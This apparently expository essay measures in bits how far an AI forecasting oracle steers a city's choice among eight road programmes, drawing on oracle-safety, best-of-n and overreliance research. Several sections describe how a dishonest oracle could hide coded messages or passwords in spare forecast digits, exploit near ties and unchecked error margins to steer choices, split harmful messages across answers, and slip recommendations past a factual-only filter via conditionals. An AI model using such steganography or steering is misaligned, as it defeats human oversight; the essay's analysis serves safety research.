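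Mutual information can also overstate influence, because it measures only how closely the report and the choice match. Suppose the city's engineers had already worked out the same ranking, and the council would have adopted their top programme anyway. The formula could still give 3 bits, although the report changed nothing. Measuring only influence requires asking whether the city would have chosen differently if somebody had swapped the report for another.

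### The other fifty bits

The choice of programme uses very little of the information the oracle sends. A forecast in whole percentages can take 101 values, so eight forecasts can carry about 53 bits. A choice among eight programmes carries at most 3 bits, so the city could ask for less information.

| What the oracle reports | Number of possible reports | Room in the report | Most that can reach the choice |
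|---|---|---|---|
| Eight forecasts in whole percentages | About 10¹⁶ | 53 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight forecasts to the nearest 10% | About 214 million | 28 bits | 3 bits |
| A ranking of the eight programmes | 40,320 | 15 bits | 3 bits |
| The name of the top programme | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

In an honest report, the extra room holds useful facts. B's 25% shows the city which programme to fall back on, and A's 50% shows that it may well need a fallback. But these figures also affect people in ways the menu doesn't cover. In earlier examples, a high forecast brought in a ministry's money or made a contractor complacent. A councillor whose favourite programme got 10% might lose an argument about something else next year.

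A dishonest oracle could use these 53 bits to send a message. They are enough to encode any string of eleven letters. A program that reads the report, or a later copy of the oracle, could treat the digits as a code, while the council would see eight ordinary-looking percentages.

The city could prevent most of this by having a simple program read the forecasts and show the council only the name of the top programme. But that would also leave the council with very little to judge the oracle by, since it couldn't weigh A's advantage over B against its cost or notice that a figure looked odd.

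### Answers that are safe only one at a time

Influence adds up over repeated decisions. Twenty decisions like this one allow 20 × 3 = 60 bits of influence, enough to pick out one of about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of choices. If the city followed the top forecast only 80% of the time, the answers could still carry about 34 bits.

The second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits influence by restricting the oracle to a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless. In the most extreme version, it can say only yes or no. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, for example by persuading someone to release the oracle, and permit only shorter messages.

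People always read this oracle's answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. That makes some answers hard to grade. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle (Armstrong, 2019), describes a hypothetical funder who asks the oracle to choose among a million AI safety projects. The answer carries about 20 bits. To have something to compare the oracle's choice with, the funder pays for both that project and a second one chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice has done better after a year.

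Vetting each answer separately is no longer a safeguard when people combine the answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 permitted answers, so the designers have to vet only 64 entries. But the reader sees one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and nobody has vetted the pairs. If people can't grade the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both can gain from its effects.

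Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. A single oracle must likewise maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers.

The city would easily break these rules. Its report of eight percentages can carry ten times the 5 bits allowed, and even an oracle that only named programmes would exceed the limit with its second answer. If the city asked twenty questions in a month about targets a year away, it couldn't grade any answer before asking the next.

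Actions can also combine badly without any hidden message. Suppose one answer leads the city to close an ambulance station because a neighbouring station can cover the area, and another leads it to narrow the only road out of that neighbouring station. If the city asked both questions before acting on either, each forecast might be correct if nothing else changed. The city would find the problem only by asking about the two changes together, and twenty decisions with eight options each have far too many combinations to ask about.

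### How good the choice was

Mutual information ignores whether the city chooses well. An oracle whose reports always led to the worst programme could have just as much influence as one whose reports always led to the best. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a measure that takes preferences into account:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

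If the city ranks its programmes by their chance of success, adopting A counts for log₂(8/1) = 3 bits and adopting B for log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Adopting any of C to H counts for 0 bits, because all eight programmes are at least as good. These figures depend heavily on which programmes are on the menu. If staff added eight hopeless ones, A's figure would rise to 4 bits, although the roads would be no safer.

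A ranking also leaves out how much better one option is than another, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out. A would count for 3 bits and B for 2 even if A's chance were 26% instead of 50%. The post looks at two ways to include the size of the improvement, and finds a fault in each:

- The first takes the benefit one would expect by default, measured from the worst possible outcome, and asks what share of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Anyone can push the result towards zero by adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that never happens.
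- The second, from John Wentworth, converts utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) into probabilities. Doubling every utility leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, but it doubles the number of bits by which one action beats another.

### Picking the best of a random batch

Developers of language models use a different measure when they sample several answers and keep the one that scores best. They want to know how far this moves the model from its usual behaviour. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of

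(chance of an answer with selection) / (chance of that answer without selection)

over the answers that selection produces. For the best of n random candidates, researchers commonly give the divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For eight candidates this gives 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. The figure is below 3 bits because the winner of a batch isn't always exceptional. The best possible candidate becomes about eight times as likely as before, which is 3 bits, but a mediocre one that won a weak batch gains much less.

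*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. The formula is nearly exact when the same candidate is unlikely to turn up twice in a batch. If there are only two possible candidates, equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, no matter how many draws there are. With eight draws it is about 0.96 bits, while the formula gives 1.74.

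This measure fits the city's case if the eight programmes are a fairly random sample of the ideas its staff tend to have. Adopting the best of them then diverges by at most 1.74 bits from adopting one such idea at random. But the divergence depends on what the city would have done without the oracle. Suppose it would have adopted B 90% of the time and each of the other seven programmes equally often, and with the oracle it always adopts A. The divergence is then log₂(70), or about 6.1 bits, while the mutual information with eight programmes is at most 3 bits.

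Divergence is useful because it limits how much selection can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider candidates whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a selection process with a divergence of K nats can raise the expected quality by at most

σ × √(2K)

For the best of eight candidates, this limit is about 1.55σ, and the true average gain is about 1.42σ. Returns diminish quickly. Increasing the divergence 20-fold, from 3 bits to 60, raises the limit on the gain only from about 2σ to about 9σ.

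The gain also depends on how well the selector can tell good candidates from bad. In the same model, the selector learns about quality from M comparisons between pairs of candidates, and the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the chance that a given candidate is relevant to the question at hand. Aouad and colleagues tested this by letting a large language model stand in for the true judge of quality and training smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of the predicted shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. For the city, this suggests that a longer menu is worth having only if the forecasts are good enough to rank it.

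### What information adds to control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much a controller gains by looking at a system before acting on it. A handbrake, to use an example from their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, does the same thing whatever state the car is in. They call this open-loop control. A closed-loop controller first gathers some information about the system. Their theorem is

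ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where ΔH_closed is how far a closed-loop controller can reduce the system's entropy, ΔH_open is the most an open-loop controller could achieve, and I is the mutual information between the controller and the system. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make the switch's position any more certain. Looking gives it one bit of information, which is enough to ensure that the switch always ends up off.

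If the oracle's report gives the city 3 bits about the state of the roads, the city can make the future at most 3 bits more certain than it could have without consulting the oracle. But an outcome can be more certain without being better. Adopting A leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the city will meet its target, because the odds are even. Adopting C leaves only about 0.47 bits, because C will probably fail. By this measure, C gives the city more control because its outcome is easier to predict, which is also why a forecaster graded on accuracy prefers it.

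*Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the result, shows that the theorem is also easy to misread. The open-loop figure is the best result any controller could achieve without looking, across all starting situations, including ones much easier than the actual one. The inequality can fail if one uses only the actual starting situation.

The limit is often loose, too. In one of the post's examples, a controller tries to match a hidden string of five binary digits. If it succeeds, the string resets to zeros, and otherwise nothing changes. A controller that can see four of the digits reduces the string's entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. An open-loop controller can remove at most 1 bit. The theorem therefore shows that this controller must have at least 1.17 bits of information, although it actually has 4.

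Wentworth asked a similar question about optimisation. He measured, in bits, how many different goals an actor could reliably bring about, and conjectured that observing N more bits could add at most N bits to that number. He then found a counterexample in which a 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. An actor who has to guess the password gets through so rarely that the channel carries less than a billionth of a bit on average, but an actor who has observed the password can send about a million bits. This is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's result because they measure how certain the outcome becomes, while Wentworth measures how many outcomes the actor can choose between.

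Eight percentages can encode a 50-bit password. So a report that supplies only 3 bits to the city's choice could have a far larger effect elsewhere, if the oracle knew a password and some reader or program used it. The report would be only one part of the cause, because somebody would already have built the system it unlocks and connected it to something powerful.

### Information without discretion

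None of these measures accounts for the oracle's discretion, which is how far it can vary an answer without becoming detectably less accurate. Discretion over the choice can also be expressed in bits, as log₂ of the number of programmes the oracle could put at the top.

An oracle that reports exact, honest forecasts can supply all 3 bits of influence without having any choice about what to report. If the roads had been different, the forecasts would have been different, and the city might have adopted another programme. But given the actual roads, only one report is correct.

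Now suppose the city has a standing order to adopt whichever programme the oracle names, and asks it, "Which programme will we adopt?" Any of the eight possible answers would come true if the oracle gave it. The answer again supplies up to 3 bits of influence, but this time all of them are discretion. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst kind to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing.

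Most forecasts fall between these extremes because nobody can check them exactly. If A's true chance were 50% and B's were 49%, and the city couldn't detect errors of up to two percentage points, the oracle could put either one first, which gives it one bit of discretion. With the original figures of 50%, 25% and 10%, it could change the order only if larger errors went undetected.

| Largest error the city can't detect | Programmes the oracle could put first | Discretion over the choice |
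|---|---|---|
| 2 points | A | None |
| 13 points | A or B | 1 bit |
| 21 points | Any of the eight | 3 bits |

The table assumes that the city can check all eight forecasts equally well. If the city checks only the forecast for the programme it adopts, the oracle can make any programme rank first by reporting that programme's chance exactly and understating the others. The oracle then has all 3 bits of discretion, even if the city can detect any error in the forecast it checks. Trying programmes at random, as several schemes in the previous section require, reduces the oracle's discretion as well as its incentive to lie.

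An oracle can have discretion without making any error. In the earlier ministry example, one of the two accurate forecasts for A leads the city to choose A and the other leads it to choose B, so the oracle has one bit of discretion.

*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) develops a closely related measure for ordinary prediction software. Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so one model might refuse a bank loan that another would have approved. For each case, Hsu and Calmon treat the choice of model as a message and calculate how many bits of it one could recover from the prediction. Their measure is 2 raised to that number. It ranges from 1, when all the models agree, to the number of possible classes, when every class has at least one model that predicts it with certainty.

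One of their examples shows why near ties matter. One model gives two classes probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. The predictions are so similar that they reveal only about 0.0003 bits about which model produced them. But someone who always picks the more likely class will make opposite decisions with the two models, a difference of one bit.

Hsu and Calmon use the example to argue for measuring disagreement in the predictions themselves, because a cut-off exaggerates it. That is sensible for judging how far the models disagree, but an oracle's control is better measured at the decision. The city adopts whichever programme has the highest prediction, so a tiny freedom in the numbers gives the oracle complete control over a choice between two programmes.

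The city can take this control back by settling near ties itself. When the top forecasts differ by too little for it to check, it could adopt the cheapest of those programmes or draw lots. Hsu and Calmon similarly suggest showing people the conflicting predictions and letting them decide how to resolve the conflict, for example by averaging or picking at random.

This wouldn't remove the oracle's discretion over details that don't affect the city's choice. If errors of up to two points either way can't be detected, each forecast can take five whole-number values. The oracle could then send any of 5⁸ = 390,625 reports, all of which would lead the city to choose A. That gives it about 18.6 bits to use for a code or for influencing readers in other ways, even though it has no discretion over the programme.

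An oracle may have discretion without using it for anything. Hsu and Calmon recount that the statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. The differences between them served no purpose. Whether an oracle would use its discretion to steer outcomes depends on how its developers reward it.

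The 3 bits of information matter if planning means searching for the best action, because they show that the forecasts determined the result of the search. If planning means steering, only the oracle's discretion matters, and an honest oracle that the city can check well may have almost none.

### Options and stakes

The main objection to measuring influence in bits is that the number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on what is at stake. *Measuring Optimization Power* itself gives the example of a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting that switch takes one bit, fewer than the three bits needed to choose among eight colours for a city's litter bins.

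A low-bandwidth oracle probably can't talk anyone into releasing it with a one-word answer, but it can still give the wrong answer to an important question. A commenter on *Contest* imagined people asking such an oracle to choose among several courses of action when a hostile AI is about to emerge. One course would stop the hostile AI. Under another, the hostile AI would win and give the oracle the highest possible reward. The commenter expected the oracle to advise against the course that would stop the hostile AI. It could do so even if it had only two possible answers.

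In Aouad and colleagues' formula, σ, the spread in quality among the candidates, represents the stakes. If the effects of the candidate programmes typically differ by about ten deaths a year, three bits of selection can save at most about 20 lives a year compared with a random choice, or lose at most that many if the oracle steers towards bad programmes. If the effects differed by ten thousand deaths, the same three bits could save or lose about 20,000 lives. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which doesn't describe a menu with seven ordinary options and one catastrophe.

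Keeping the number of bits small still gives some protection against rare disasters. Picking from a batch of n random candidates can make any kind of candidate at most n times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw, because a candidate has to be in the batch to be picked. If one in a million staff ideas would be disastrous, a menu of eight such ideas has at most an 8 in a million chance of containing a disaster. That limit holds even if the oracle is trying to cause one. A menu of a billion ideas would contain about a thousand disasters for the oracle to choose from.

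A short menu is therefore safer only if each entry is very unlikely to be disastrous. If a government asks what would happen if it did or didn't launch its missiles, the answers carry at most one bit of influence over its choice, but that is enough to lead to the worst outcome.

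## Whether people simply take the branch that looks best

The claim that the oracle has in effect chosen the city's programme assumes that the council adopts the one with the highest forecast. A council with a standing order to adopt that programme does so by definition. Other councils can ignore the report, and if a council follows it 80% of the time, the oracle has only about 1.7 of its 3 bits of influence. Studies of how often people follow machine advice have mostly tested single recommendations rather than menus.

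Counting how often people agree with a machine overstates its influence, because they may have held the same view already. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two better measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

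If the council first put A's chance at 30%, then read the oracle's 50% and settled on 45%, the weight would be 15/20 = 0.75.

### Right and wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured answer switching in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. In the first experiment, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's first answer.

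In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 61% switched even if the adviser had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and about 90% switched regardless of the adviser's record. The students had felt unsure about the fifth question, so roughly 40% would have switched by chance.

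The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the adviser's influence. The last question was now whichever one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had a conversation with the adviser, while the others saw only a one-line message stating an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

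| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One-line answer, with feedback | One-line answer, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The other results suggest that people learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if somebody shows them the right answers.

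Eight bare percentages are more like the one-line message than the conversation, so a council that already felt sure about B might well keep it. The council would probably be easier to sway if the oracle also argued for its figures. The city gets much worse feedback than the students did. It waits a year or more to learn what happened under one programme, and if it misses a target after a forecast of 50%, it learns very little about whether the forecast was right.

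In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people sided with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. But the advisers were told to persuade, and the participants had little at stake. A council choosing a road programme can consult engineers and must answer to voters, and nobody has run the same test on a council.

Earlier research also found that people follow wrong advice. Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among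 the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

Other researchers have found the opposite tendency. Jones and colleagues cite 2015 work on "algorithm aversion", in which people trusted computers too little, and 2019 work on "algorithm appreciation", in which they trusted them too much. Some recent results also show people underusing good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher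 than the doctors without it.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 20-minute discussions with GPT-4o, in which 2,302 people in the UK took part. Of those who discussed personal matters such as their health, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Both figures are based on self-reports, and some people may have planned to do what GPT-4o advised anyway.

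The experiment closest to the city's choice is about hiring, where people also picked from a list. Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. HR Dive reports that they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. People therefore seem easiest to influence when they have no strong preference among the options, and an oracle also has the most discretion when the options are close.

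### Approving what a machine proposes

A council could also treat the top forecast as a proposal and vote on it. The best figures on how people handle such proposals come from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the individual actions it asks permission for. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

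Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Still, the decline over a session suggests that repetition matters. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of single actions. Plans, like road programmes, come up less often and leave more to disagree about. A city that asked the oracle about every traffic light would probably come to approve its answers much more automatically.

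Reviewers also do less when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By the end of the study, each reviewer was handling about twice as many proposed code changes as in early 2025.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
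| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the thinner review caused no sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The pattern in public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

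### A recommendation, a list or the evidence

The city can show the council only the top programme, all eight forecasts in order, or the evidence for and against each programme with no ranking. Tim Miller proposed the last approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options, but people decide which of the others to examine, and it then gives them the evidence for and against those. Miller wanted people to rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

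The first controlled test, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), supported him. Participants classified house prices from six facts about each house. Those who received evidence without a recommendation made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than those who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they also rejected right advice slightly more often.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. The 375 participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

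| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Both | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but showing people evidence did slow them down. In the last group, which came closest to Miller's proposal, only 63% opened the evidence on both sides every time, so a council that has to ask for the arguments against a programme may never read them.

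Presentation can also change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. An AI that was right 70% of the time gave some of them recommendations, while others explored the evidence without one. Accuracy was about the same in every group. To separate skill from caution, Benk and Miller calculated

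skill = Z(hits) − Z(false alarms)

caution = −½ × [Z(hits) + Z(false alarms)]

Hits are the share of real themes a person accepts, false alarms are the share of absent themes they accept, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who accepts more themes of both kinds becomes less cautious without becoming more skilful. Every group that saw recommendations was less cautious than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone. Knowing more about the subject made people more skilful but had no effect on their caution.

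*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar effect when it varied how much of an AI's advice participants could see. The AI was right 75% of the time. With the richest display, people followed correct advice more often than with the plainest (77% against 68%), but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). The richer display made people accept more of the advice without making them better at telling whether it was correct.

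There is less evidence on lists. Kornowicz cites one experiment in which a short list of the most likely options helped people classify images more accurately. The city's eight forecasts are effectively a ranked list even if the oracle prints them alphabetically, since anyone can sort them. Without the numbers, the council would have to do more of the comparison itself, but the experiments don't show that it would reliably choose better.

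A recommendation can also lead people to think again if they have already formed a view. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a test of AI support for medical emergencies, several participants said they reconsidered their first decision when a recommendation contradicted it. The council could get the same benefit by recording its own ranking before opening the oracle's report.

### Why the winning forecast is usually too high

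Suppose the council always picks the programme with the highest forecast, and the oracle is honest. The forecasts can still be wrong because the oracle has limited data, and picking the highest favours programmes whose forecasts happened to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Imagine a different menu on which all eight programmes have a true chance of 30%. Each forecast has an independent error that follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Any single forecast has a 91.7% chance of being less than 6.9 points too high. The chance that this holds for all eight is

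0.917⁸ ≈ 50%

so half the time the winner is overrated by more than 6.9 points. Its average error is

1.42 × 5 ≈ 7 points

where 1.42 is the average of the highest of eight draws from a standard bell curve. The city therefore adopts a programme with a forecast of about 37% and gets one with a 30% chance. With a thousand equally good programmes, the multiplier is 3.24, so the winner is overrated by about 16 points and its forecast is around 46%.

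The programmes don't have to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the programme with the highest forecast and b the one that is really best. The forecast for w is at least as high as the forecast for b, and the true chance of w is no higher than that of b. Therefore

forecast for w − true chance of w ≥ forecast for b − true chance of b

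The right-hand side averages zero, because errors in the forecast for b are as likely to be high as low. The left-hand side, which is how far the winner is overrated, must then average zero or more.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better. On the city's usual menu, A leads B by 25 points, so with 5-point errors B would come out ahead only about once in 5,000 times. But if the true values of three programmes were spaced only 5 points apart, the city would pick the best one 73% of the time, and the winner would be overrated by 2.7 points on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the estimates for three evenly spaced options like these. The original paper's figures implied that the winner would be overrated by only 1.1 points.

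The effect is also smaller when the forecasts share errors. If the oracle's forecasts are too optimistic about drivers in general, all eight rise together and the error doesn't favour the highest one. A single oracle probably makes many errors of this kind, so 7 points is likely too high for a real menu of eight similar programmes.

The effect is worse when one decision leads to another. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses this problem for decision trees. In the earlier two-year example, the forecast for the junction survey assumed that the city would take the better of two options next year. If the oracle works out which is better from imperfect estimates of both, it will tend to overrate the survey. The speed cameras involve no later choice, so their forecast doesn't have this bias. An honest oracle can therefore overvalue programmes that keep more options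 open.

### Shrinking the forecasts

The standard correction is to move each forecast towards a prior, which is what one would expect before seeing it. If both the true chances and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is

corrected forecast = m + w × (forecast − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average chance for programmes of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true chances and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast's error. Suppose m is 20% and τ is 10 points. A new kind of crossing has a forecast of 40%, but there is so little data on it that σ is also 10 points. Its corrected forecast is 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30%. A well-studied speed limit has a forecast of 35% and a σ of 5 points, so its corrected forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 15 = 32%. After the correction, the city should choose the speed limit.

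When every forecast has the same σ, the correction never changes the order of the programmes. It still matters if the city is deciding whether any of them is worth its cost. If all the programmes really are equally good, τ is zero and every forecast shrinks to the average.

Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by corrected estimates removes the optimizer's curse, but Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the prior used in the correction. The Scientist AI's target is the Bayesian posterior, which already includes a prior, so an oracle that matched it exactly would give forecasts that had already been shrunk. Those forecasts would still depend on the prior being right, and a trained network only approximates the posterior, so some of its remaining errors would still make the chosen option look better than it is. The correction also assumes that errors are accidental. If an oracle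 understated A to steer the city towards B, shrinking both estimates towards the same average would leave B ahead.

Shrinkage also can't repair a question that leaves something out. Suppose programmes that slow traffic are both better at preventing deaths and worse for shops, with a correlation of 0.5 between a programme's chance of meeting the target and the damage it does to trade. If both follow bell curves and every forecast is exactly right, the winner among eight random programmes will on average be

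0.5 × 1.42 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

more damaging than a typical programme. The winner among a thousand will be about 1.6 standard deviations more damaging. The harm grows with the length of the menu although no forecast is wrong, because the city is selecting strongly for something that tends to come with the harm. Armstrong's warning that people would depend on a tool's summary of each plan applies here too, since the council sees only the chance of meeting the target.

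### What a human choice can add

The council can weigh factors outside the question, such as the cost of each programme, or conclude that the target was a mistake. This is the clearest way a human choice contributes, because the council doesn't have to forecast better than the oracle to do it.

People may also know things the oracle doesn't. An engineer might have heard that a bridge will close next spring, which would send lorries past the junctions that A is meant to protect. But overruling good forecasts out of general doubt usually makes decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those. Overall, they were right at most 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The engineer would do better to add the bridge closure to the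 question and ask for all eight forecasts again.

Experts reviewing a specific case can do better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They caught most of these, and working with the model led to fewer errors overall. Road engineers who know the junctions might also catch a strange forecast, provided they see the reasons for it as well as the number.

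The council can also refuse the whole menu. If it simply takes the option with the highest forecast, it will adopt a programme even when all eight are bad, unless staff have listed "do nothing" as a ninth option. Refusing can protect the city when the oracle ranks a disastrous option first, but only if somebody recognises the danger, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Since recommendations seem to make people less cautious, the council should set its limits before it reads the report. For example, it could decide to reject any option that has a chance below 30% or closes an ambulance station.

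## What a factual-only filter still protects once conditionals are allowed

A city can limit the questions it asks the oracle as well as the programmes it will accept. The factual-only filter bars questions about what to do, and is meant to ensure that the oracle informs people and they make the choice. But if the filter admits conditional questions, the city has little left to do except find the largest of eight forecasts.

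### How conditionals get past the filter

The simplest filter checks how a question is worded. It would reject "Which programme should we adopt?" and accept any question about whether a statement is true. It would therefore accept questions about cause and effect, such as whether adopting programme A would give the city a 50% chance of meeting its target. It would also accept rankings, such as whether programme A has a better chance than the other seven. Once the city has stated its goal, it can turn almost any question about what to do into a question of fact.

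Two entries to *Contest*, the 2019 competition for safe questions, show how forecasts can produce recommendations for action. One proposed asking the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee could first ask the oracle "What would happen if the next action is X?" for many different actions, then ask it what the committee would recommend after seeing those predictions. Every answer in the chain is a forecast, but the entry was titled "Superintelligent Agents". The other entry asked the oracle for the most useful message that people would write a week later to their past selves. Another contestant pointed out that the message could suggest an action.

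A stricter filter might ban "if" and allow only plain forecasts, such as "How likely are we to meet the target?" The answer still depends on which programme the city adopts, so the oracle has to assume a choice, and the ban stops the city from asking which one. If the oracle assumes B, it will report 25%. Now suppose the council would switch to A after any forecast below 30% and would otherwise keep B. A forecast below 30% then makes the true chance 50%, and any other forecast makes it 25%, so the plain question has no accurate answer. The conditional questions still have definite answers, 50% for A and 25% for B.

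The strictest version allows only questions about the past and about how well things work. Suppose 61 people died on the city's roads last year, 34 at junctions and 27 elsewhere, and the target is 50 deaths or fewer. The oracle reports that rebuilding junctions as programme A proposes cuts deaths there by 30%, and that the measures in B cut deaths elsewhere by 20%. The expected number of deaths is then

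with A: 61 − 0.3 × 34 = 50.8

with B: 61 − 0.2 × 27 = 55.6

The actual number of deaths will vary by chance. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of 50 deaths or fewer is about 49% with A and 25% with B. The city has therefore reproduced the oracle's two forecasts to within a percentage point, using only a spreadsheet. It had to assume that last year was typical and that the effects carry over to its own roads, whereas an oracle making a direct forecast would have accounted for any differences. But a filter could block this arithmetic only by banning facts about what works, which are most of what the city wants to know.

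### What the filter still keeps out

Some protection remains if the filter also requires the asker to supply a complete statement and the oracle to reply with a number. The oracle then can't propose a programme that nobody listed, so it can't search an enormous space of plans for one that scores well. Banning "should" is not enough by itself, because "What is the cheapest way to cut road deaths by a fifth?" is a factual question that the oracle has to look for options to answer.

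A bare number also contains no arguments, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a conversation swayed far more students than a one-line message did. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting answers further, to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It warns that giving a probability to even three significant figures leaves an oracle more room to hide a message, although people would need fewer follow-up questions. It also concedes that short answers can still steer people through their content.

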